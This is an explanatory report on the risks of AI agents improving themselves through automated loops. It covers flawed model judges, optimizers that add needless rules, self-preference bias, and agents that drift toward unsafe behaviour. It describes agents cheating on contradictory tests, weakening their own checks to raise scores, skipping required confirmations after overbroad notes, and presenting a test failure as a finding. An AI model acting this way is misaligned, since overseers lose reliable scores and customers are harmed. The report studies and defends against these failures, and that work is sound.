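| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce generous marking | 44.4% | 0.69 |
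| 3 | Maximum scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Added verification steps | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

None of the rewritten rubrics improved exact agreement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the output, so that the judge gave its reasons before its score. Exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9%.

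A likely explanation is that a language model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text before it. Reasons written before the score can influence it, but if the score comes first, the model then writes reasons that fit it. Wahi's broader lesson is that a model can ignore advice in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed order of output.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The rise from 42.6% to 51.9% is a difference of five codebases, from 23 to 28, and the original rubric had already matched 25. Each figure comes from a single run. Wahi says that repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, which makes chance alone a less likely explanation, but the paper doesn't measure the variation properly.

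The reference ratings are also weaker than they first appear, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases. A model rated the other 39, after Wahi had tuned it until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. For those 39, the experiment measured how well one model agreed with another. Wahi admits that this gives a model the same authority that the paper warns against.

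During tuning on a subset of 15 codebases, the judge reached 80% exact agreement with human ratings, but with the same prompt, agreement fell to 51.9% on all 54. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting, meaning that the prompt had adapted to the 15 examples. If these were the same 15 that the engineers rated, the use of a model to rate the other 39 could also explain part of the gap. Either way, the 80% figure would have been a poor guide to how the judge would perform on new code.

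Asking for reasons first takes almost no extra effort, so it seems worth trying even on this evidence. But the improved judge still disagreed with the reference on nearly half of the codebases, and a loop that let it make the final decision would have many errors to exploit.

The rest of Wahi's evidence has similar limits. The suites contained 9 to 100 cases, most had fewer than 20, and every model came from one developer's model family. These limits matter less for the individual failures, because one promoted placeholder is enough to show that this can happen. But Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work and did not search for them systematically, so we can't estimate from the report how common they are.

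### Rules for failures that never happened

In most of Wahi's cases, a harmful or empty edit raised the score. An optimizer can also add an unnecessary rule without changing the score. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a small test in which the right response was to change nothing.

The test used records of a simple board game, with each move labelled legal or illegal. An optimizer read twelve games and could switch on any of four guards, which are small programs wrapped around the game-playing agent. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule". In the games that mattered for the test, every move was legal and no such violation had occurred.

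Wang and colleagues ran five models 12 times each in every condition. The score was the share of games without a failure once the chosen guards were in place. When all moves were legal, the score was 100% from the start, so no guard could improve it. Ordinary code, rather than another model, checked whether the violations the optimizer cited were real.

| What the optimizer received | Runs that switched on the special-rule guard |
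|---|---|
| Games with a real violation | 60 of 60 |
| Legal games with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games in which some moves repeated a square | 15 of 60 |
| The same games, with a statement that the rules were complete | 0 of 60 |
| The same games, with a neutral instruction | 0 of 60 |
| Legal games with patterns that resemble no familiar rule | 0 of 180 |

When a real violation was present, every model correctly chose the guard. In the 15 mistaken runs, the optimizer typically reported that the agent had broken a rule by playing on the same square again. Many board games restrict repeated or occupied positions, but this one had no such rule.

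Three conditions had to coincide for a single proposal to go wrong:

- The games contained a pattern that resembled a rule from other games. Moves that shared a column, followed a diagonal or used the corners never triggered the mistake.
- Nothing told the optimizer that the list of rules was complete.
- The instruction assumed that there were failures. It described the records as failing games and asked for guards that would remove the failures.

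Removing any one of these brought the count to zero, although 0 of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

An ordinary company loop could easily meet all three conditions. Its optimizer's job is usually to fix failures, and few companies can list every rule that applies to their work. For example, the shop's loop might read a batch of properly handled chats in which several customers each asked for two refunds on the same day. The optimizer might mistake these requests for fraud and add a rule that sends "duplicate claims" to an employee. The unnecessary guard in the game blocked no legal moves, but this rule would delay honest customers who had received two broken items.

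The rate varied greatly between models. GLM-5.1 made the mistake in 11 of its 12 runs, Qwen3.7-max in 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 1, while the other two models never did. The average of 25% therefore mostly reflects one model. Three models that Wang and colleagues added later made the mistake in 2 of 36 runs. A company would need to test its own optimizer to learn how often it makes the mistake.

#### Why loops keep these rules

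Wang and colleagues then ran the optimizer for four rounds in a loop that could add guards but never remove them. The loop accepted any addition that didn't lower the score. After the first round, 1 of 60 runs had the unnecessary guard, and after the fourth, 11 did.

The optimizer in this experiment had a neutral instruction and could see that the score was already perfect. Neutral wording had prevented the mistake in a single proposal, but it wasn't enough here. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer's role, since having to propose additions every round puts some pressure on a model to find one. GLM-5.1 added the guard in only 5 of 12 runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had never added it in a single proposal, also did so in 5.

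If a new run acquires the guard with probability q in each round, the chance that it has the guard after k rounds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Wang and colleagues measured q as 5%, so the chance is 19% after four rounds and would be 64% after twenty. The 64% figure is probably too high, because seven of the 11 runs acquired the guard in the second round and only one did in the fourth.

Once an unnecessary guard is in place, removing it doesn't change the score, so the score gives no reason to remove it. A stricter loop that accepts only changes that raise the score rejects the guard when it is proposed on its own. But when the games also contained real failures, 2 of 60 runs proposed the unnecessary guard together with useful ones. The useful guards raised the score, so the loop accepted them all.

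Letting the optimizer delete guards helps somewhat. In a related test, models removed a useless guard 88% of the time when only asked to look again, and 94% of the time when they had a record of what each guard contributed. But the models followed the record without checking it. When the researchers falsified it so that a useful guard appeared to contribute nothing, the models deleted that guard 96% of the time.

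#### Requiring verified evidence

The remedy that worked was to make the optimizer cite, for each guard, a game containing a failure that the guard would remove. Code checked each citation against the record. With this requirement, none of the 60 runs adopted the unnecessary guard, and all 60 still adopted the two guards that the games needed.

The shop could use the same rule for many edits. A proposal to correct the refund period would have to cite a chat in which the agent refused a refund on, say, day 45, and a program could check the order date, the refusal and the policy in force. A claim that the agent was impatient with a customer is harder to verify. A person or another judge would have to confirm it, and if a judge does, its errors can again affect which edits are accepted.

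The experiment used one artificial game, and unnecessary rules are hard to measure, as the researchers found in a follow-up about computer security. At first, optimizers seemed to add needless defences in 59 of 60 runs. But some of the supposedly harmless texts were real attacks, and a flaw in the set-up made other texts look suspicious. After the researchers corrected both problems, optimizers added defences in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and 9 of 60 without, which is not a significant difference. A rule that looks unnecessary may have a real cause, so a team should check the evidence before deleting a rule as well as before adding one.

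### Do models favour their own work?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good work from another source. It matters in an improvement loop because the same model may do the work, write the edits and grade the results.

If self-preference adds the same amount to the old and new scores, it cancels out when the loop compares them. It doesn't cancel out when a judge compares an employee's wording of the refund skill with the optimizer's rewrite, or when a company compares agents that run on different models. The loop could then gradually replace good human instructions with text that scores higher only because of the judge's bias.

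This bias is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers should prefer them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises earlier studies for failing to separate bias from justified preference. A fairer method compares the rank an answer gets from the model that wrote it with the rank it gets from other models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) did this with medical answers. Every judge, including those whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did.

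Hiding which model wrote each answer, the obvious safeguard, removed only about 8% of the bias in that study. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem at first to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, where they found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know the source. The judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, whether or not the labels were true.

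The results probably differ because Chae and colleagues designed a task that avoids the stylistic clues of ordinary generated text, whereas the medical answers kept them. A judge may favour a familiar style even when no name is attached, and a name can add a separate bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that recognition matters, since the bias was much stronger for outputs that judges identified as their own, especially on a coding benchmark. Support chats and skills are ordinary text, so hiding names is sensible but unlikely to be enough.

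Using a judge from the same model family may not help either. In the medical study, judges favoured answers from their own family about as much as they favoured their own. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models. A judge from another developer is therefore a better choice, although it would still have followed Wahi's wrong tax label.

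*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), it found that greater capability did not reduce judges' self-preference and could make it worse.

When a model judges its own work against that of other models, it can be impossible to tell whether a high score reflects skill or favouritism. Inc. Russia reports an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems. GPT-6 Astra judged all 135 papers, including its own. It found no violations of research standards in 21 of them, 11 of which were its own. Scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. Its grades are therefore weak evidence that it did the best work, although it may well have done so.

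Models can also misread a faulty test without favouring anyone. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. In an improvement loop, the same mistake could lead the optimizer to rewrite a sound skill when the test was at fault.

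## Can an agent become less safe by learning from its own work?

An agent can become less safe by learning from its own work even if nobody attacks it and every rating it receives is accurate. Suppose the shop's support agent keeps notes on past chats, including the customers' ratings. Customers who got a refund mostly gave five stars, and those who got repair advice gave three. The ratings are honest, but the agent may infer that refunds make a chat go well and offer one to a customer who only asked how to descale a kettle.

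Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use a similar refund example in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, the first systematic study of the problem. They call this problem misevolution, or unintended harmful change in an agent that results from its self-improvement.

Tests before launch may catch a flaw in the original model, but misevolution appears later, in an agent that may have passed those tests. The model's weights can be the same as at launch, because the change is often in a note, a skill or a tool. The lesson also remains after the chats with the happy customers are over, so the note about refunds can affect every later chat in which the agent reads it.

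### From good ratings to bad habits

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe responses jumped. They found in the logs that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. That one incident seems to have been enough to cause the jump, although this was a single simulation with few test requests.

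For a larger test, they wrote 40 short work histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each listing past actions and the feedback they had earned. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had earned good feedback even though it now harmed the user or the company. For example, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the histories, none of the seven models gave an unsafe response. But the researchers wrote the misleading patterns into the histories, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often such patterns arise in real work.

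Stored experience can also make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work on real software bugs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had used. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the summaries but only 54.4% with them, and the share for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the summaries, it neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

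When the prompt told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently, refusals rose to 66.9% and harmful completions fell to 13.1%. This instruction takes almost no effort to add, so it seems worth including, but the agent was still far less safe than it had been without memory.

The same study found problems in other parts of the agent. Eight models wrote tools for harmless tasks, such as unpacking an archive file, and then faced a similar task in which a tool without safety checks could do damage. On average, they handled 65.5% of the second tasks unsafely. Sometimes the saved tool lacked these checks, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The main results don't include agents that wrote new code each time, so it's unclear how much of the unsafe behaviour came from reusing tools.

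Changing an agent's weights can also make it less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) cites a computer-use agent that completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before it trained itself and 55.3% afterwards. According to the survey, it is an open question whether a loop with no human input can keep an agent safe over many updates.

### Can harmless work have the same effect?

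*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a company could avoid misevolution by letting its agents learn only from harmless tasks, which would exclude bad lessons like the overpaid refund. Using seven models, the researchers had agents store experience from ordinary web and household tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests.

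The rate rose in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks). On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chance could explain a rise of six tasks in 100, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain a rise in every comparison.

When the agents added experience as they worked, safety fell early and did not recover. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, the rate for Qwen3-32B rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That increase is small compared with the starting rate, so most of the danger in this case came from the original model.

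Zhao and colleagues also looked at cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the experience described how to do things, such as find an object, pick it up and put it somewhere. It contained little about when to stop or refuse, so it made the agent more likely to act.

Other unsafe responses occurred because the experience had taught the agent the correct output format, so it could now complete harmful tasks that it had previously failed for technical reasons. This explained 38.9% of the changed responses for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks. In these cases, the agent had arguably become more capable rather than less cautious, although the harm would be the same.

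The extra text in the prompt did not cause the decline in safety. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful browser tasks when its prompt included stored experience, but 38% when equally long additional instructions replaced that experience. Retrieving more pieces of experience at once also made the agents less safe, even though each piece was harmless.

Storing examples of refusals as well kept the rate of harmful actions down, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they refused too often. If a shop filled its agent's memory with rejected fraud attempts, the agent might turn away honest customers.

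How quickly an agent gets worse affects how a company should monitor it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a 1% loss of safety with each update would be hard to notice but add up to about 40% after 50 updates (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.395). That figure is a calculation, and the measured patterns vary. Shao and colleagues saw a gradual decline in models that retrained their weights but a sudden one in the customer-service simulation, while most of Zhao and colleagues' agents got worse early and then levelled off. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a gradual decline, so it's safer to compare it with the agent at launch as well.

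### Permission that outlasts the task

Newer models than those in these two studies have a related problem. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The agent then finished the chore and could write a note for future sessions.

The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment. In each task, asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped this step in less than 1% of runs. With a note, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

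Liang and colleagues distinguish two errors that can cause this. Let H be the situations the user's permission covered, M the situations the note covers, and A the situations in which the agent acts on the note.

- If M includes situations outside H, the agent wrote the note too broadly. For example, a manager tells the shop's agent not to bother asking about one £5 refund, and the agent writes "do not ask before issuing refunds".
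- If A includes situations outside M, the agent applied the note too broadly. The note might correctly mention the £5 refund, but the agent treats it as a sign that the manager dislikes questions in general.

Both errors occurred. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. But when the agents received the original conversation instead of a note, they still skipped the necessary step in 10% to 60% of runs, so better notes would solve only part of the problem. Broader notes also weren't reliably more harmful, so a reviewer can't find the dangerous ones just by reading them.

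In another of their experiments, agents first repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and took notes. They then worked on tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so the only way to pass was to cheat. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Claude Fable 5. In an improvement loop, an agent that has learned to edit failing tests could also weaken the tests that are supposed to catch its bad updates.

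These rates are high partly because every high-stakes task contained a hidden problem and the agent was always shown the note. In everyday work, most payments are fine, so skipping the check usually does no harm and a company might not notice the habit for a long time.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared self-improving personal assistants with otherwise identical ones that couldn't change themselves. A program searched for harmless learning tasks that led to unsafe behaviour later. In the cases it found, the self-improving agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests and the unchanging agents failed none. This difference greatly overstates the general risk, because the program looked for tests that only the self-improving agent would fail.

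Across all the tests that the search tried, the self-improving agents failed 32% (1,105 of 3,435) and the unchanging ones failed 24% (833). Even this difference may be too large, since the search kept revising the tests to make the self-improving agents fail. Saved tools and skills caused the most trouble. For example, one agent wrote a tool that showed private details by default and hid them only when asked to.

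Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before it responds. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools and skills. When the fault is inside a tool, the agent's reasoning can look sensible.

### How an unsafe skill reaches a later task

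Suppose the shop's agent skips the identity check to satisfy an impatient customer, and the improvement loop saves this successful chat as a quick-refund skill. Weeks later, someone else makes an ordinary refund request, and the agent sends the money without checking who they are. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) gives a similar programming example, in which an agent turns a workaround that bypasses permissions into a general repair skill.

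Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, point out that three things have to happen before such a skill does harm:

1. The agent or its improvement loop writes the unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. A later task retrieves that skill.
3. The agent follows the unsafe part.

The researchers built a benchmark that records each step separately. It has 525 tasks, split into 25 episodes of 21. Each episode has three rounds of three malicious tasks followed by three related but harmless ones. After every three tasks, the system updates its skills. The episode ends with three harmless tasks in a new session. Between tasks, they erase everything except the skill library, so any lasting change in behaviour must come from the skills.

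Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw), all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. They paired each agent with each of five methods for learning skills and also tested Hermes's built-in method, which made 21 combinations. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 did harm there.

The 15 cases differ a lot in severity. With the EvoSkill method, every agent did harm in at least a quarter of the final tasks. At the other extreme, OpenClaw with the SkillClaw method did harm in one of 75, no more than it did without learning any skills. Using a second judge model gave 14 harmful combinations instead of 15.

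The method SkillOpt never led to harm in the new session, although on OpenClaw it wrote unsafe skills that applied very broadly. The agent didn't retrieve those skills, which is only slightly reassuring because a change to how it searches its library could bring them into use.

Learning often made the agents more useful too. In 15 combinations, agents that learned completed more of the harmless tasks during the learning phase than agents that didn't. In 17, they also carried out more of the malicious tasks. A company that chose a learning method by its success rate on ordinary tasks could therefore pick a dangerous one.

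#### What this implies for ordinary use

Nine of the 21 tasks in each episode are malicious, a far higher share than most companies' agents would face. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless tasks, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% (23 of 1,575 tasks). An agent used only by trusted employees for routine work should therefore have little trouble of this kind.

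But a few malicious tasks are enough to cause a problem. In a separate experiment with two of the combinations, the first three malicious tasks raised the rate of harm from 16.0% to 35.3%, and six more raised it only to 41.3%. The rates were high even without malicious tasks, so the increase is more informative than the levels. A shop's support agent talks to the public, so it will meet some fraudsters. If a fraud succeeds and the loop counts the chat as a success, the fraudster's method may end up in a skill.

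The low rate of harm after harmless learning seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' results because the two studies measured different things. Mao and colleagues' final tasks were routine requests similar to the earlier ones, while Zhao and colleagues tested the agents on harmful requests. Liang and colleagues used tasks that needed an extra check. These results suggest that lessons from harmless work are fairly safe while the work stays the same but become risky when the agent applies them to something new.

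### Auditing skills when they are written and reused

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeEvolve, which a company can add to an existing learning method. It works as follows:

1. When the learning method proposes a skill, a model reads it along with its history. The model gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages.
2. Another model call deletes those passages or narrows rules that are too general. It can't add anything. The repaired skill replaces the original only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. If the repair fails, the original goes into the library with its audit record attached.
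3. When the agent looks for a skill, the system favours skills that have been useful and have a low risk.
4. If a task ends in harm, the system records this against every skill that the task retrieved. It retires a skill after two such records, or once its risk reaches 0.6.

The second step lets a skill into the library even if the system can't repair it, so the later steps have to keep the agent from using that skill.

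Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with two learning methods and compared it with other safeguards. The figures below cover the 150 harmless tasks in the new sessions.

| Safeguard | Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |
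| SecureClaw, which applies fixed security rules | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper, which adds safety skills and a separate watcher | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| Removing unhelpful skills, with no safety information | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm by about four fifths, but the agent also completed 19 fewer of the 150 tasks. Mao and colleagues' claim that usefulness stays within 0.4 points applies only to tasks during the learning phase. The loss seems to come mainly from retiring skills that mix useful and unsafe steps. Without retirement, the agent completed 60.7% of the final tasks and harm rose only to 5.3%, although the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often.

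The variant SafeEvolve-UP is designed to keep more of the useful material. It preserves a skill's structure during repairs and tests the repaired version on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. It also puts doubtful skills into a reversible quarantine before retiring them. These changes recovered most of the lost usefulness but resulted in two more harmful tasks out of 150.

SafeEvolve compares less favourably with the other safeguards. SecureClaw allowed only one more harmful task than SafeEvolve, and the agent completed 29 more tasks with it. Removing unhelpful skills, without considering safety, prevented more than half of the harm and gave the best completion rate. SafeEvolve's clearest advantage is that the agent retrieved far fewer unsafe skills, which might matter more with a model that follows its skills more closely. On these results, though, a company using OpenClaw could reasonably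 start with the simpler options.

None of the safeguards much reduced the share of malicious tasks the agent carried out, which was 70.4% with no safeguard and 66.0% with SafeEvolve. SafeEvolve also relies on a model to recognise unsafe text and harmful outcomes, so the judge errors described earlier can cause it to accept bad skills or retire good ones.

### When two safe updates are unsafe together

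Suppose one edit to the shop's refund skill removes the photo requirement for small refunds, and a separate edit to the system prompt raises the limit for small refunds from £20 to £200. Each edit might be reasonable by itself, but together they let anyone claim up to £200 without a photo.

Updates to an agent can be harmless separately but unsafe together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a compositional safety failure in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. In their example, a rule lets everyone in an authorised group use the stored bank accounts, but no account is stored yet and Bob is not in the group. One update adds Bob to the group in the prompt, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Neither update alone gives Bob access to an account, but together they do.

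To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They counted a failure only if the agent was unsafe with both updates but safe in the other three runs. Each update also had to leave the agent able to do the task. The updates came from existing learning methods, and nobody designed them to cause harm.

| Benchmark | Unsafe combinations | Still unsafe with the monitor |
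|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 2 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | 0 |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues say these figures don't estimate how common the problem is in deployed systems. The AgentDojo tests used 60 variants of one request to calculate a refund and only 11 updates, so a few bad pairs could account for many of the 22 failures. Eleven combinations on Agent-SafetyBench are too few to give a useful rate. The 1.5% rate comes from the broadest set of tasks, but even a rate that low would matter in a company that makes hundreds of updates.

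Testing every pair wouldn't be enough either. The researchers found another 18 failures that occurred only when three updates were combined, although each update and each pair was safe. The number of combinations also grows quickly. If an agent has ten versions each of its memory, instructions and tools, there are 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 ways to combine versions from two or three of these groups. An eleventh memory version adds another 11² − 1 = 120.

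Instead of testing all of these in advance, their monitor keeps a map of components that might affect one another, and a model removes the implausible links. After an update, the system revises only the nearby part of the map. During a task, the monitor tracks which components are in use. Once all the components in a linked group are active, it checks the agent's next action before the action takes effect. In the example, it would run this check once Bob's membership and the stored account were both in use.

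The monitor reduced the failures between pairs from 43 to 3. It checked 20% to 34% of the agent's actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task, compared with 81 to 140 seconds for checking every action. A delay of half a minute is acceptable for a nightly report but awkward in a customer chat.

The monitor would probably do less well in a company. In the experiment, it judged actions by each benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, which the researchers also used to count failures. The shop has no such ready-made definition and would have to write its own rules or rely on a judge. It is also uncertain how much the monitor reduces the agent's usefulness, because the comparison doesn't include an agent without any safeguard. With the monitor, the agent completed the user's task in 55% to 63% of the combinations, slightly more than when the system checked every action.

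## Which technical checks keep a loop from harming itself?

Some edits can change the test meant to check them, so relying on the test alone is too risky. If a loop can rewrite the judge that grades its edits, a rising score no longer shows that the agent has improved. A company therefore has to decide what the loop may edit before choosing how to check the edits.

### What the loop may edit

The online shop's loop needs to edit the refund skill, the other skills and the tool descriptions. Four other things should stay out of its reach:

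- Graders, meaning the test chats, their expected answers and the judge. A change to any of these can raise the score without improving the agent.
- Logs. Employees need an accurate record to find out what went wrong, and the loop's own diagnoses depend on it too.
- Permissions, such as which accounts the agent may open and how much it may pay out. They limit the damage when the other checks fail.
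- Safety restrictions. The rule that sends refunds above £200 to an employee means that the agent settles fewer chats by itself. If the score counts settled chats, deleting the rule would raise it.

An instruction not to change these files is weak protection, because the optimizer is a language model and may misread or ignore it. It's safer to run the loop under an account without permission to change them.

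*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined records of real self-improvement runs and found edits that raised scores by weakening checks. The risk probably depends a lot on the model. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested how often models pursue a score instead of doing the task, and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Fakti.bg, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). These tests did not involve improvement loops, so the rates may not carry over, but a company that switches its optimizer to a different model could change this risk without realising it.

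Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, gave a loop about as much freedom as possible. The same model solves a batch of tasks and then rewrites the harness that runs it, starting from a 49-line program. Because the model may change almost any part of the harness, all the safeguards sit outside it:

- A fixed layer of software calls the model, carries out its commands and records each run. The agent can't edit this layer, so it can't alter its own logs.
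- A program accepts an update only if it changes nothing except the harness.
- Tasks run in isolated environments. While the model is writing its edits, it can reach only a few websites, such as package registries.
- In evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests enter the environment only after the agent has finished.
- A script scans the evaluation records for suspicious behaviour, and other agents examine what it flags. A confirmed case of cheating scores zero, although Xu reports none.

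Xu also capped the number of lines each update could add, lowering the limit from 500 in the first round to 100 in the fifth. In early trial runs without a cap, the harnesses filled with patterns that applied only to individual tasks. A cap also makes it easier for a person to read each edit properly.

*Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can add notes, memories and skills but can't rewrite its base prompt, which contains the most important policies. The shop could put its rule about injuries in the base prompt. This protects the rule's wording but not necessarily its effect, because the agent could still add a note that minor burns don't count as injuries. Such a note couldn't weaken a limit that the payment software enforces.

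### Separating proposing, judging and applying

The loop also needs a division of labour. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes Google's five-stage process for improving agents: collect test cases, run the agent on them, grade the traces, analyse the failures, and make a targeted fix. The developer then runs the agent again, grades the new traces, analyses the failures, and compares the results with the earlier ones.

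Google requires a separate evaluation service to score every proposed fix, whether it comes from a coding agent, an automated optimizer or a developer. Melnyk and Dai explain that an optimizer that scores its own work learns to raise the score without improving the work.

In one example, a developer worries that a travel-planning agent ignores changes customers make partway through a conversation. Google's standard graders detected these failures but scored them together with other criteria. In one conversation, the agent ignored a customer's new hotel request and still scored 0.80 because it met the other four criteria. The process therefore added a separate measure for this fault. After a fix, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%. There were only four failures before the fix, all in simulated conversations, so the example is better evidence for measuring a specific fault separately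 than for the size of the improvement.

Melnyk and Dai advise developers to treat the scores as a guide rather than the truth, and to trust changes between runs more than any single score. This is reasonable if the grader makes the same errors in every run, but it fails when an edit changes those errors, as the instruction to apologise warmly did in the shop.

PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response to the failures of model judges, divides the work further. It has four roles:

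- The critic reads failed test cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not suggest new wording, which makes it harder to invent a diagnosis that justifies a favourite edit.
- The optimizer drafts the edit. It can't run tests or apply its own work.
- The Teacher, a reviewing model, approves or rejects the draft but can't write to the prompt.
- The orchestrator is the only role with tools. It runs the tests, applies approved edits and keeps the records.

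No role can both propose a change and apply it, so one misbehaving model can't complete a harmful edit alone. But separate roles don't guarantee independent judgement. All four of Wahi's roles ran on the same model family, so they could easily miss the same problems.

### PROCTOR's acceptance rule

Let S be the current prompt, p a proposed edit, and S ⊕ p the prompt with the edit applied.

- M(p) is 1 if the edit passes every mechanical check, and 0 if it fails any of them.
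- T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves the edit, and 0 if it doesn't.
- R(S) is the share of training cases that the agent passes with prompt S.

The orchestrator applies the edit only if

M(p) = 1 and T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The loop keeps an edit only if it passes the mechanical checks, the Teacher approves it, and the pass rate does not fall afterwards. The Teacher cannot override a failed mechanical check. After three failed attempts, the orchestrator ends the round and restores the last good version.

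Xu's loop lacked the second condition and accepted any update that ran. Two strong models still raised their harnesses' scores on held-out tasks by about 5 points, but GPT-5.6 Luna made its own harness worse. To save space, it added a mechanism that deleted old parts of a conversation, including users' requests and other information the agent needed, so its runs became longer. Luna treated the long runs as useless repetition and, over three more rounds, cut the history it kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its average score ended 9.2 points below that of the 49-line starting program.

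Comparing pass rates would probably have caught a fall that large, but running the tests uses many tokens. In the one PROCTOR run with a full record of token use, the critic, optimizer and Teacher together used about 15,000 tokens, while the tests used about 45 million, or 3,000 times as many. PROCTOR therefore runs the mechanical checks first, since they need almost no compute, then the Teacher's review, and only then the tests.

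Even when a loop compares pass rates, it can accept an edit that fixes five cases and breaks four. It can also accept an unnecessary guardrail that doesn't change the score, unless it also requires verified evidence of a failure.

### The five layers

The acceptance rule is only as good as the tests behind it. PROCTOR protects them with five layers of fixed controls:

1. A sandbox. The agent under test works in a clean environment without file tools or results from earlier runs, so it can't look up the expected answers.
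2. Restricted roles. The critic, the optimizer and the Teacher start each round with no memory of earlier ones. They have no tools and see only what the orchestrator sends them.
3. Mechanical checks. An edit may change at most two instructions, or five if the critic has called for restructuring, and add at most one example. It may not tell the agent to read files, browse, run commands or call outside services. The edited prompt must still load and specify the same output format.
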